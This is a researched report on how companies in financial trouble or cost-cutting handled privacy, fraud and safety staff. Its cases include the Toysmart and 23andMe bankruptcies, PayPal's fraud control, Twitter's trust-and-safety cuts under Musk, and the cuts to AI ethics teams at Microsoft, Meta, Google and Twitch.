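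On 22 May 2000 Toysmart announced that it was closing and selling its assets, and it offered its customer list for sale. TRUSTe, a non-profit that had licensed Toysmart to display its privacy seal, alerted the FTC. Creditors forced the company into bankruptcy in June. On 10 July the FTC sued. In announcing the case, it argued that a company deceives its customers if it promises never to share their data and then offers the data for sale.

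Later that month the FTC voted three to two for a settlement. Toysmart could sell the list only with the entire website, and only to a company in a related business that accepted the old privacy promise. The buyer would need customers' explicit consent to use their existing data in new ways. If the court did not approve such a sale or a reorganisation within a year, Toysmart would have to destroy the list.

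One of the dissenters, Orson Swindle, objected that a sale on any terms broke the promise, because "'never' really means never". The same argument would apply to a failing AI company's safety promises. The other dissenter, Sheila Anthony, wanted Toysmart to give customers notice and a choice first. *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* supported the settlement with reservations and cited predictions that pressure to make a profit would lead many dot-coms to sell data. Two other failed retailers, Boo.com and CraftShop.com, had already put their customer databases up for sale, according to the Bangor Daily News.

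Nobody bought Toysmart's customer list to use it. Buena Vista Internet Group, the Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart, offered $50,000 to have it destroyed. Internet News' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case* reports that the creditors held out for more, and that in August 2000 the judge postponed a ruling until they had an acceptable buyer. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) reports that the judge approved Disney's offer in January 2001. Customers kept their privacy partly because a rich shareholder was willing to pay a small sum for it.

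### The privacy ombudsman and 23andMe

Congress responded in 2005 by creating the consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on a proposed sale of personal data. The law requires an ombudsman in some cases, but the judge can reject the advice.

The law requires an ombudsman in fewer cases than its supporters suggested. The company must be selling data outside its ordinary business and through a particular kind of bankruptcy sale, not through a reorganisation plan. The data must fit a narrow definition that excludes information bought from data brokers. On the day the bankruptcy began, the company must also have had a privacy policy that forbade the transfer. On a strict reading, it could avoid an ombudsman by weakening its policy the day before.

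Bradley's *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* (2023) found 141 cases between 2005 and mid-2020 in which an ombudsman filed a written report on a sale of consumer data. US companies and other debtors filed at least 6,600 reorganisation cases every year from 2008 to 2021, but most of them probably had no customer data worth selling, so the low number of reports is weak evidence by itself. Bradley's stronger evidence is that dozens of companies took steps to avoid having an ombudsman appointed, and that the ombudsmen's reports mostly followed the terms of the Toysmart settlement. He calls the system "privacy theater", although he credits the ombudsman in the RadioShack bankruptcy with helping to protect much of the most sensitive data on 117 million people. Salazar (2009), a frequent ombudsman who says he drafted the provisions, was more favourable and stressed how often ombudsmen had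 met difficult deadlines.

Bradley also explains why privacy suffers in a failing company even before any sale. Technical staff can find other jobs easily and tend to leave first, taking their knowledge of where the data is and what the company promised. Fines also become a much weaker deterrent, because a company with no money cannot pay them.

The system's hardest test came in March 2025, when the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which had about 13 million customers, filed for bankruptcy. Rising competition and inflation had hurt the company, but perhaps the greatest strain came from legal claims over a 2023 breach in which hackers reached the personal data of about 7 million people. A security failure had therefore helped cause the shortage of money, whereas the usual worry is that a shortage of money will cause security failures.

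23andMe first asked the court to rule that it didn't need an ombudsman and offered to hire its own "data representative" instead. It dropped its opposition in April after federal and state officials objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Agrees to Back a Privacy Advocate for Customer DNA Data* (2025). The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, could not conclude that the proposed sale complied with the company's privacy policies or with state genetic-privacy laws. He recommended that 23andMe ask each customer for explicit consent before transferring their data.

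Judge Brian Walsh declined to require this and in June approved the $305 million sale to TTAM, a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive. His ruling, *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri), gives three reasons. Customers would be dealing with the same business under the same privacy policy, with some new protections. TTAM might abandon the purchase if it had to seek consent. And the company could instead complete the deal through a reorganisation plan, which would require no consent but might cost $20 million. The third reason relies on the gap for reorganisation plans that Bradley had criticised two years earlier.

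Under the sale, TTAM promised not to share personal information with insurers, and customers kept the right to delete their accounts, which about 1.9 million had done by the time of the hearing. But destroying the data, as in the Toysmart case, was no longer realistic. Disney could have Toysmart's list destroyed for $50,000, whereas customers' genetic data was central to a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars to its creditors.

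In July 2026 the court approved $46.75 million for victims of the breach, or less than $7 for each person affected (Claims Journal, *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims*, 2026). Days later the judge ruled that California could not seek damages over the breach (Stempel, *California cannot seek damages from 23andMe successor over 2023 data breach*, 2026). In October the state agreed to accept $6 million, subject to the court's approval (Smalley, *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*, 2026).

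### Fraud at PayPal

The online payment company PayPal needed fraud prevention. A thief with a stolen card number could open an account, pay an accomplice and withdraw the cash, leaving PayPal to cover the chargeback.

One of PayPal's founders recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2024) that fraud, at its worst, took well over 1% of the money passing through the company. He believed that Visa at one point had the right to cut PayPal off from card payments. Cards supplied 50.5% of PayPal's business in the second quarter of 2001, and MasterCard had already fined it, according to *PayPal not as safe as everyone thinks?* (2001), a reposted news report on the company's stock market filing. PayPal therefore needed fraud prevention to keep operating, and its contracts with the card networks also required it.

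Accounts of the losses differ widely. Sequoia Capital's *PayPal*, a history by one of the company's investors, refers to $10 million a month. The news report on the filing gives $8.9 million for unauthorised card use in all of 2000. The filing may have left out other kinds of fraud, but its figure is safer to use because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors.

PayPal responded with a 75-member antifraud team and a program that searched 180,000 transactions a day for signs of abuse, according to *Busting the Web Bandits*, a magazine article from about 2001. That was 2,400 transactions for each team member, far too many to check by hand. Engineers also made fraud harder to commit by confirming that users controlled their bank accounts. PayPal deposited two small random amounts and asked the user what they were, a method described in Commoncog's *PayPal Poisoning the Competition*.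 By the end of 2001, PayPal's fraud rate had fallen to about 0.37%, compared with an average of around 1% for online payments.

The fraud rate can determine whether a payment company makes money. Suppose a company handles $100 million a month and keeps $800,000 after paying the card networks and its other costs, but before fraud. At a fraud rate of 1.2%, it loses $400,000 a month, while at 0.37% it makes $430,000. Processing more payments at the same fraud rate would increase that loss or profit.

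Fees helped save PayPal, along with fraud control. The service had been free, but the company began charging for it when the crash came. About 95% of users moved to paying, and PayPal went from heavy losses to nearly covering its costs within six months, according to Spearhead's *In PayPal’s Early Days, We Lost Money on Every Transaction*. It broke even by September 2001, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Initial Public Offering (IPO)* (2004). The fees would have been of little use, however, if the card networks had cut PayPal off. Several competitors, including Bank One's eMoney Mail, closed or sharply reduced their services amid widespread abuse, although the bust may have weakened them too.

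The bust gave PayPal more reason to spend on fraud prevention, because investors would no longer cover its losses and every fraudulent payment brought it closer to running out of money.

### The Singularity Institute

One organisation that later became important to AI safety also began with dot-com money. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins had made his money from an internet business he sold before the crash. The institute first aimed to speed up the creation of AI more capable than humans, but Yudkowsky soon began to worry that such systems could be dangerous. In 2001 the institute published his long proposal for "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals would remain good for people.

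The institute seems to have survived the bust mainly because it was tiny. It had no customers or shareholders to lose, and it supported little more than Yudkowsky's own research, so a few committed donors could keep it going. Relying on so few donors also made it fragile. If the Atkinses had kept their wealth in internet shares or lost interest, the institute might well have closed before it found other donors.

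Larger donors came after the recovery. In 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to the institute. Much of his early fortune came from eBay's $1.5 billion purchase of PayPal in October 2002, so the institute's new money also came from the technology industry.

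## Twitter, 2022–2023: which safety staff were cut

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. By early January 2023, roughly 5,000 of Twitter's 7,500 employees had been fired or had left, according to Wagner (2023) in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to make Twitter disclose how many safety staff it had lost.

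eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the company's figures for 27 October 2022, just before Musk took over, and for 31 May 2023. Some of the company's answers to the regulator were wrong or incomplete at first, and it corrected them after the deadline.

| Staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
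| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All other trust and safety staff (calculated) | 1,063 | 438 | −59% |
| **All trust and safety staff** | **4,062** | **2,849** | **−30%** |
| Public policy staff (listed separately) | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The figures for other staff are the total minus the engineers and both kinds of moderator. This assumes that the total includes all three groups and that they do not overlap, which eSafety's summary does not confirm. The Asia-Pacific figures give some reason to doubt this, because they show 111 trust and safety staff in the region, including contractors, but 2,053 moderators. The company must have left most moderators out of the regional total.

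If it also left moderators out of the global total, other staff fell from 3,783 to 2,794, or 26%. But Twitter had only about 2,500 employees in total by January 2023, so many of those 2,794 people would have to be contractors who didn't review posts. A fall of 59%, which assumes the total included moderators, is more plausible but still an estimate. On that assumption, contract moderators rose from 64% to 81% of trust and safety staff.

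Most of the people in the total were contractors, so its 30% fall is not directly comparable with the loss of two thirds of Twitter's employees. Among employees, Twitter lost a larger share of its safety engineers than of its workforce as a whole, and a somewhat smaller share of its moderators.

### Why contract reviewers stayed

Contract reviewers cost much less than safety engineers. Suppose an engineer costs $300,000 a year and a contract reviewer $20,000. Losing 224 engineers would save $67 million a year. Dismissing all 2,613 contract reviewers would save $52 million and leave almost nobody to read users' reports.

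Reviewing posts also requires ongoing work by staff, whereas detection software keeps running after its engineers leave. The software gets worse gradually as abusive users learn to evade it and nobody updates it, so a manager looking for quick savings may see no immediate harm in losing the engineers.

Some of the losses were resignations. Many employees left after Musk demanded a "hardcore" working culture. eSafety's figures do not separate resignations from dismissals.

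Ella Irwin, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, said the January 2023 cuts had spared daily moderators. The May figures roughly support her claim for contractors, but more than half of the moderators Twitter employed directly had gone. The January cuts also reached senior specialists, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region and, according to Wagner's sources, people working on misinformation policy and state media.

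Twitter also lost staff who knew particular countries. In Australia, its only trust and safety worker and all three public policy staff left. Public policy staff deal with governments and community groups, and the company told eSafety that it had no formal engagement with any First Nations organisation during the period.

### The Trust and Safety Council and the ethical-AI team

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council was a group of outside organisations and experts who advised the company without pay. When Musk took over, he promised a new content moderation council and said Twitter would not make major content decisions or reinstate accounts before it met. Twitter disbanded the old council in December 2022 and told eSafety that no other advisory body had replaced it.

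Twitter announced a general amnesty for banned accounts in November 2022 and had restored 6,103 of them by the end of May 2023. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, understands that figure to cover Australia alone. Of these, 194 had been suspended for hateful conduct. The company said it assessed the risk of every account it restored, but it did not monitor any of them more closely afterwards.

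The ethical-AI team, another advisory group, lost nearly all its staff in the first round of layoffs in November 2022, around the time that Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon were also cutting or rearranging such teams. In 2021 the team had found that Twitter's photo-cropping software slightly favoured white faces over black ones, and Twitter largely stopped using the software. The company later told eSafety that it had run no tests on its recommendation systems to reduce the spread of hateful conduct. That answer also covers nine months when the team still existed, so the layoffs cannot fully explain the lack of tests.

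### Response times

Twitter's median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets, and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay for direct messages is more serious because Twitter had no automated tools for finding hateful conduct there and relied entirely on users' reports. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* describes users waiting "up to 28 hours", but 28 hours is the median, so about half of the responses took longer.

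The share of reports that Twitter upheld hardly changed. It found a breach of its policy in 0.86% of about 865,000 reports before the purchase and in 0.75% of about 830,000 afterwards. The second period was two months shorter, so the daily average rose from roughly 3,100 reports to 3,800. This larger workload may account for part of the delay.

The steady share is weak evidence that the quality of moderation held up. Moderators could uphold the same share of reports while wrongly upholding more of them and wrongly rejecting more of them. The rules also changed in April 2023, when Twitter deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy, so a moderator could correctly reject a report that would have succeeded a month earlier. The figures do show that Twitter was already rejecting more than 99% of these reports before Musk arrived.

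### Hate speech before and after the purchase

*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) measured hate speech directly in the posts of users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. The share of hate speech in their posts quadrupled immediately after Musk bought Twitter. It then fell back, but still tended to reach levels above the previous month's peak.

Several of the same researchers later extended the work to June 2023 in *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025). At random times each day, they collected English-language posts containing slurs from a list, then used software to filter out posts that were unlikely to be hateful. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly harmful. They also collected posts containing common words such as "thing" to see whether people were simply posting more.

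The estimated number of hateful posts per week rose from 2,179 before the purchase to 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50%, while ordinary posts rose by 8%. The largest spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Without that week, the increase was still 44%. Posts with transphobic slurs rose most, by about 260%. The study counts only explicit slurs in English, and its sample of about 3,000 hateful posts is small.

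The staff cuts cannot have started the increase in hate speech, because it began just before Musk took over. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected the looser rules Musk had promised. The US midterm elections followed soon after the purchase, and Twitter restored several influential accounts suspended for promoting hate. Having fewer staff may have helped keep hate speech high, but the study cannot separate this effect from those of the restored accounts or the new rules.

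In response to such findings, the company said that the number of hateful posts matters less than how many people see them. It told eSafety that by July 2023 it had labelled more than 700,000 posts that broke its hateful conduct policy, and that labelled posts reached 81% fewer people. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes instead. Total likes on hateful posts rose 70%, while likes per post rose 13% for hateful posts and 7% for ordinary posts.

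These results count against the claim that hateful posts were reaching fewer people, at least up to June 2023. The comparison of total likes is inexact because the study gives the rise for ordinary posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly totals imply 32%. All three figures are well below the 70% rise for hateful posts.

### Sexual advertisements

The evidence on advertising is more mixed. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou, 2024) examined a random 1% of tweets from July to December 2022 and found about 35,000 advertisements. Twitter allowed sexual content in ordinary posts but banned it in advertisements. About 38% of the advertisements broke the ban, and about 63% of those were gone when the researchers checked again two weeks later.

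Twitter continued to enforce its advertising rules after the purchase. On average, 28% of each day's advertisements disappeared within two weeks, and from mid-November this rose to about 44%. The increase could mean that Twitter was enforcing its rules more strictly or that more advertisers were breaking them. The audit does not compare the removal rate for offending advertisements before and after the purchase, which would help to show which explanation is right. Advertisements with links to malicious websites became more common from December.

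Enforcement was much weaker in some languages. Twitter removed about a quarter of the offending advertisements in Arabic but less than 3% of those in Japanese, its second most common advertising language. Whether this gap grew after the cuts is unknown.

### Was Twitter overstaffed?

Some evidence supports the argument that Twitter had more safety staff than it needed. The service kept running after two thirds of its employees had left, responses to reported tweets slowed by only two hours, and the company removed more advertisements than before. Irwin said the company had merged teams that had two leaders and cut roles in areas without enough "volume" to justify them. She also said it had added staff to handle appeals.

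Low volume is a reasonable sign of overstaffing in a team that reviews posts, but a poor one for specialists. A team that watches for government propaganda may have little to do for months and then be badly needed during an election. The 75% rise in the wait for direct messages is also hard to reconcile with large numbers of idle staff, and the workers in Blackwell's study had complained of underinvestment before Musk arrived. Without staffing and workload figures from before Twitter's earlier growth, it is impossible to say how many of the lost jobs were unnecessary. Some probably were, but there is little reason to think that four out of five safety engineers were unnecessary.

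### Debt, lost advertising and Musk's view of speech

Twitter was short of money. Musk said that it was losing $4 million a day in early November 2022. He had financed the purchase partly with almost $13 billion of debt, with interest of about $1.5 billion a year, or $4.1 million a day. The interest alone was about as large as the loss he described, so in this sense the purchase created much of the shortage, although it is unclear whether his figure included the interest.

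Twitter was also losing advertisers. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The changes at Twitter were partly responsible, since many advertisers worried that their ads would appear beside hateful posts. Cutting safety staff to save money may therefore have also reduced the company's revenue.

Technology companies were laying off staff throughout this period, but few cut as deeply as Twitter, which lost two thirds of its workforce. Meta dismissed about 13% of its staff in November 2022. The downturn might have led any owner to make some cuts at Twitter, but it does not explain cuts this large. The debt and Musk's own plans for the company are better explanations.

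Several of the changes saved little or no money. The disbanded Trust and Safety Council was unpaid, restoring banned accounts created more work for moderators, and deleting protections for transgender people did not reduce the payroll. Musk's belief that Twitter had restricted speech too much explains these decisions far better than debt does. The loss of safety engineers is harder to attribute to either cause, because the company was cutting engineers of all kinds. Twitter is therefore good evidence of which safety jobs survive a sudden, severe cut, but it can't reliably show how many a funding contraction alone would eliminate.

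### Enforcement against X since 2023

In September 2023, Australia's eSafety regulator issued X a penalty notice for A$610,500 for failing to answer questions in an earlier request about child sexual abuse material, not for cutting staff. X did not pay and challenged the notice in court, and eSafety began its own case against the company that December.

The European Union has taken a similar approach with its Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce serious risks and open some of their data to outsiders. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The Commission objected to the misleading "verified" badges X sold, its poor archive of advertisements and the obstacles it created for researchers. Researchers could no longer collect data independently,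 according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Two research teams, Hickey and colleagues and Vekaria and colleagues, had lost access to Twitter's data under Musk, which ended their measurements just as the longer-term effects of the cuts might have begun to appear.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, even though the EU's board of national regulators had judged the plan inadequate overall (MLex, *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, subject to an independent audit. It is still appealing against the fine, and the US government has since announced that it will support the appeal (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

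The EU is separately investigating Grok, an AI chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, and at least 23,000 of these images were child sexual abuse material, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle argues that the act's existing duty to assess and reduce risks should have helped to prevent this.

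## Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon, 2022–2023: responsible-AI and ethics teams

Twitter's cuts followed a change of owner and a large new debt. Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon had neither, so they are better evidence of how established companies treat ethics staff in a downturn. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4% by December. Higher rates make profits expected many years from now worth less to investors, and shareholders began pressing technology companies to spend less and earn more.

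In July 2022 Meta reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and by September its shares had lost more than half their value since January, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). Profit at Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 26% in the third quarter from a year earlier, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. An activist investor complained that Alphabet had "too many employees" after its headcount had grown 20% a year since 2017, according to Fortune (2023).

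The tracking site Layoffs.fyi counted nearly 160,000 technology layoffs in 2022, according to PYMNTS's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink 'Trust & Safety' Teams Endangering Compliance* (2023). Its count for 2023 had reached 224,503 by November, according to a list reposted by Techsooper (2023), and about 40% of those layoffs came in January. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 97,171 for 2022, more than seven times its figure for 2021.

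None of the four companies was close to running out of money. Alphabet made $13.9 billion in the quarter when its profit fell so sharply. The downturn mainly put pressure on these companies to raise profits, and their leaders could choose from many things to cut.

### Microsoft's two groups

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI but eliminated its ethics and society team. The office, which dates from 2019, writes the company's AI rules and coordinates the people who apply them. The ethics and society team worked with product designers to turn those rules into decisions about particular products. A former member told Platformer that designers would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team also created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

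Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team was at its largest in 2020, with about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, Microsoft reduced it to about seven in a reorganisation and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told staff that the team was not going away but "evolving", because more of the work would happen inside product teams. On 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team. Their jobs were among 10,000 that the company cut that winter.

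Montgomery explained the October change in a recorded meeting, saying that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined and said the pressures remained the same. Team members told Platformer that leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as the company raced to release AI products before its rivals.

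Microsoft publicly gave an organisational reason for closing its ethics and society team. In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), Natasha Crampton, who leads the company's Office of Responsible AI, wrote that a single team could not meet Microsoft's goals. Microsoft had therefore moved some of the ethics and society staff into design and user research teams and invested in the team responsible for selling access to OpenAI's models. Closing the rest of the team affected seven people.

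Saving money is a weak explanation for the closure. If each of the seven employees cost $300,000 a year, Microsoft saved $2.1 million a year, compared with the $11 billion that Platformer reported it had invested in OpenAI. The team's largest reduction also came three months before the company announced its mass layoffs. The downturn may have made it easier to dismiss the last seven people, but the recording suggests that Microsoft broke up the team mainly to move faster.

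The two groups also answered to different executives. Crampton reported to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had no AI product to launch. The ethics and society team belonged to the AI organisation, so the manager who decided its future was also under pressure to release the products it questioned. This difference may have mattered as much as the difference between writing rules and advising designers, but evidence from one company is not enough to separate the two effects.

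Microsoft's other responsible-AI work grew. In May 2023 Crampton counted nearly 350 people with responsible-AI duties, of whom only 129 were full-time. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) gives a total of over 400 by the end of the year, more than half of them full-time. Full-time staff must therefore have risen to more than 200 within eight months. Even if some of them moved from other jobs, this is much better evidence of investment than the growth in the total.

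### Meta's Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI teams

Meta set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to look for potential harm to society in new products and updates. The team consulted users, academics and outside privacy specialists. It advised Facebook Dating against letting people filter potential partners by race, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking are we the baddies*.

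Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022. Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its "Responsible Innovation Team"* (2022) reported that Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals but could use the resources better in issue-specific teams. The company planned to reassign most members but did not guarantee everyone a job. In March 2023, Meta said that most were still at the company and worked directly with product teams, according to Bove's *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (2023).

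Money probably played a larger part at Meta than at Microsoft. Meta's revenue had just fallen, and Mark Zuckerberg had warned in July that many teams would shrink. But if most of the team's two dozen members stayed on the payroll, closing it saved little money. Meta mainly lost a group whose job was to look across all its products for harm that no specialist team was already handling.

Meta then made larger cuts, eliminating about 21,000 jobs, or roughly a quarter of its workforce, in two rounds, in November 2022 and from March 2023. The second round included staff in security, privacy and platform integrity, according to Shacknews' *Meta's latest cuts include security & moderation layoffs* (2023). Meta also dropped a tool, still in testing, that would have let outside fact-checkers add comments to articles. Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust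 and safety* repeats a claim that the layoffs had an "outsized effect" on trust and safety, but it gives no staff numbers to compare with the rest of Meta.

Zuckerberg wanted a higher ratio of engineers to other staff, and he promised that Meta would continue to meet its "critical and legal obligations", according to *'It's an especially bad time'* (Duffy, 2023). That promise covers legally required work and perhaps fraud blocking or content review, but it would have been hard to apply to ethicists who advise on lawful products.

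Meta formed its Responsible AI team as a separate group in 2019. The team checked the company's AI for problems such as training data that was not diverse enough, according to Startup Daily. Meta began spreading its members among product groups in 2022 and split up the team in November 2023. Most members moved to the generative AI group, which builds products such as chatbots, and some went to AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). Meta said the team's former members would continue to support responsible-AI work across the company and that the change would help it "scale to meet our future needs", according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team*.

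Meta's revenue was growing again when it split up its Responsible AI team, so the downturn is a poor explanation for the decision. The team's work could change even without layoffs, because the new managers' main task was to build generative AI products.

### Google's Jigsaw

Jigsaw is a small Google unit that builds tools for content moderation and studies what it calls "threats to open societies", including surveillance of civilians. In early 2023 Google cut Jigsaw's staff by at least a third, according to PYMNTS. Alphabet as a whole was cutting about 12,000 jobs, or 6% of its workforce (Carpenter, 2023, *Alphabet's layoff notice shows Microsoft and OpenAI are getting under the Google parent's skin*). The proportion cut at Jigsaw was more than five times as high.

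Jigsaw was also a side project, and Alphabet was cutting several of those heavily. Its health company Verily lost 15% of its staff, and its robotics company Intrinsic lost nearly 20%, according to The Information. Neither company did safety work. Distance from Google's main business may therefore explain a loss of 15–20% at Jigsaw, but Jigsaw lost a third of its staff. Because Jigsaw is small, a decision to end one project could account for the difference.

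Google's YouTube also lost safety specialists. The layoffs left one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide, according to a source quoted in The New York Times' *Combating Disinformation Wanes at Social Media Giants*. YouTube still had moderators to apply its existing rules, but one person can't follow elections and health scares in dozens of countries and also revise the rules.

Google said that reports of cuts to its responsible-AI teams were inaccurate and that it was still investing in them. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* reported that Google did not say what proportion of the 12,000 employees it laid off worked on AI ethics. Google could have dismissed some ethics staff and still been investing in the teams if it added others elsewhere. It had also lost ethics researchers during a boom. In 2020 it fired Timnit Gebru, a leader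 of its ethical-AI research, in a dispute over a paper criticising large language models, and several senior colleagues later left.

### Amazon's Twitch

Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, cut 400 jobs in March 2023, about 15% of its staff. Liao reports in *Twitch lays off employees via Google Meet video calls* that its chief executive said user numbers and revenue had grown more slowly than expected. The number of staff who monitored abusive and illegal behaviour also fell by about 15%, former employees said in Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023). Twitch closed a new team that monitored the ethics of its AI work.

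Twitch's operational safety staff therefore lost jobs at almost exactly the company-wide rate, while the advisory team lost all its staff. The comparison is useful because both groups had the same employer and chief executive and went through the same round of layoffs. However, it relies on former employees' estimates, and the advisory team might have been vulnerable because it was new, whatever it worked on.

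Twitch had also been relying more on contractors to answer users' reports. A former safety employee told Duffy that this seemed to make managers comfortable with cutting their own staff. The former employee argued that outsourcing is riskier for live video because harm happens during the broadcast, before anyone can check the material. Employees had also been rewriting policies to make them clearer and had helped launch an online safety centre. Contractors who work through a queue of reports have little time for such projects.

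### Dozens among tens of thousands

Only dozens of ethics staff lost their jobs at these companies and Twitter, according to Information Age, while the companies laid off tens of thousands of people. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether ethics teams lost more than their share, because the teams were tiny to begin with. A 5% cut to a team of 30 would remove one or two people.

| Group | Cut to the group | Wider cut for comparison |
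|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Team closed; 7 jobs lost at the end, after most members had moved | About 4.5% of Microsoft |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Team closed; most of about 24 people reassigned | About 13% of Meta, two months later |
| Google, Jigsaw | At least a third | 6% of Alphabet |
| Twitch, abuse monitoring | About 15% | About 15% of Twitch |
| Twitch, AI ethics | Team closed | About 15% of Twitch |

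Every advisory team in the table lost a larger share of its staff than its company did as a whole, but Microsoft's result depends on who counts as its ethics staff. If the seven people cut worked full-time, they made up about 5% of the company's full-time responsible-AI staff, close to the 4.5% cut across Microsoft. They were only 2% of the 350 people with some responsible-AI duties. Microsoft closed the team that worked most closely with designers, but it did not cut its responsible-AI staff as a whole unusually deeply.

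The table also covers only teams whose cuts the press reported. Reporters had little reason to write about a company that kept its ethics team intact in 2023, so these cases probably exaggerate how badly such teams fared across the industry.

Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, which studies online safety, told Duffy that Twitter's early cuts had "provided cover" for other companies. This may be true of the 2023 layoffs. But Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team before Musk bought Twitter, and Microsoft broke up most of its ethics and society team in the month of the purchase, so Twitter's layoffs did not prompt those decisions.

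### The fall in job postings

Job postings, which cover many more employers, also fell. On the recruitment site Indeed, postings with "trust and safety" in the title fell 70% between January 2022 and January 2023, according to PYMNTS. Another site, ZipRecruiter, found that technology companies' postings for "people safety" jobs outside cybersecurity fell by about half between October 2022 and January 2023.

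Technology hiring in general also fell, but probably by less. In late January 2023, technology postings on ZipRecruiter were still about 2% above their February 2020 level, according to Tech Brew's *Tech hiring has fallen close to pre-pandemic levels* (2023). If they had also fallen 70% in a year, they would have started at 3.4 times the February 2020 level, which is unlikely, especially as Tech Brew reports that hiring had peaked in mid-2021. The comparison is rough because it combines two websites, and the Indeed figure covers employers in all sectors.

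Postings measure hiring, so total employment may have fallen by much less than 70%. A company with 100 safety staff might advertise ten vacancies one year and three the next, and still have more than 90 staff. Trust and safety is a small field, so hiring freezes at a few large companies could account for much of the fall. For people who had just lost their jobs, however, postings mattered more than total employment. A moderation manager or policy specialist who left Meta in early 2023 was looking for work while the other large employers were cutting similar jobs.

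### How ethics staff justified their work

In 2022, Microsoft's ethics and society team tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that including an artist's name in a prompt could produce images almost impossible to tell from that artist's work. In a memo, the team made a business case for addressing this, warning that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking living artists' names and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither measure before it launched the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the concerns in the memo.

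The memo fits the pattern in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews, in which ethics staff mostly won changes by appealing to regulation or product quality. Such arguments tie ethics work to a business calculation that can change. When Microsoft relaunched its search engine Bing with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. A possible complaint from artists was unlikely to delay a product with that much revenue at stake.

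Reputation is also a weak argument for keeping safety teams. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Duffy that technology companies had built up their safety teams and "all they keep getting is criticized". She suspected that chief executives had started to wonder whether the investment was worthwhile.

Legal risk is more persuasive, but it can also work against ethics staff. An employee who warns in writing that a product may break the law gives managers a reason to fix it. If they don't fix it, the warning can become evidence against the company in court. Platformer notes that this makes ethics teams unwelcome in some companies. Managers who fear lawsuits may therefore prefer staff who check products against agreed rules over staff who look for new problems.

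### The surviving groups in 2026

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has kept expanding its role. Microsoft says that over the past year more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite its main AI rules, and staff analysed more than 100 laws and proposals. In the year to June 2026, staff also supported pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, about ten every working day. That count does not measure how often a review led to a change or a delay.

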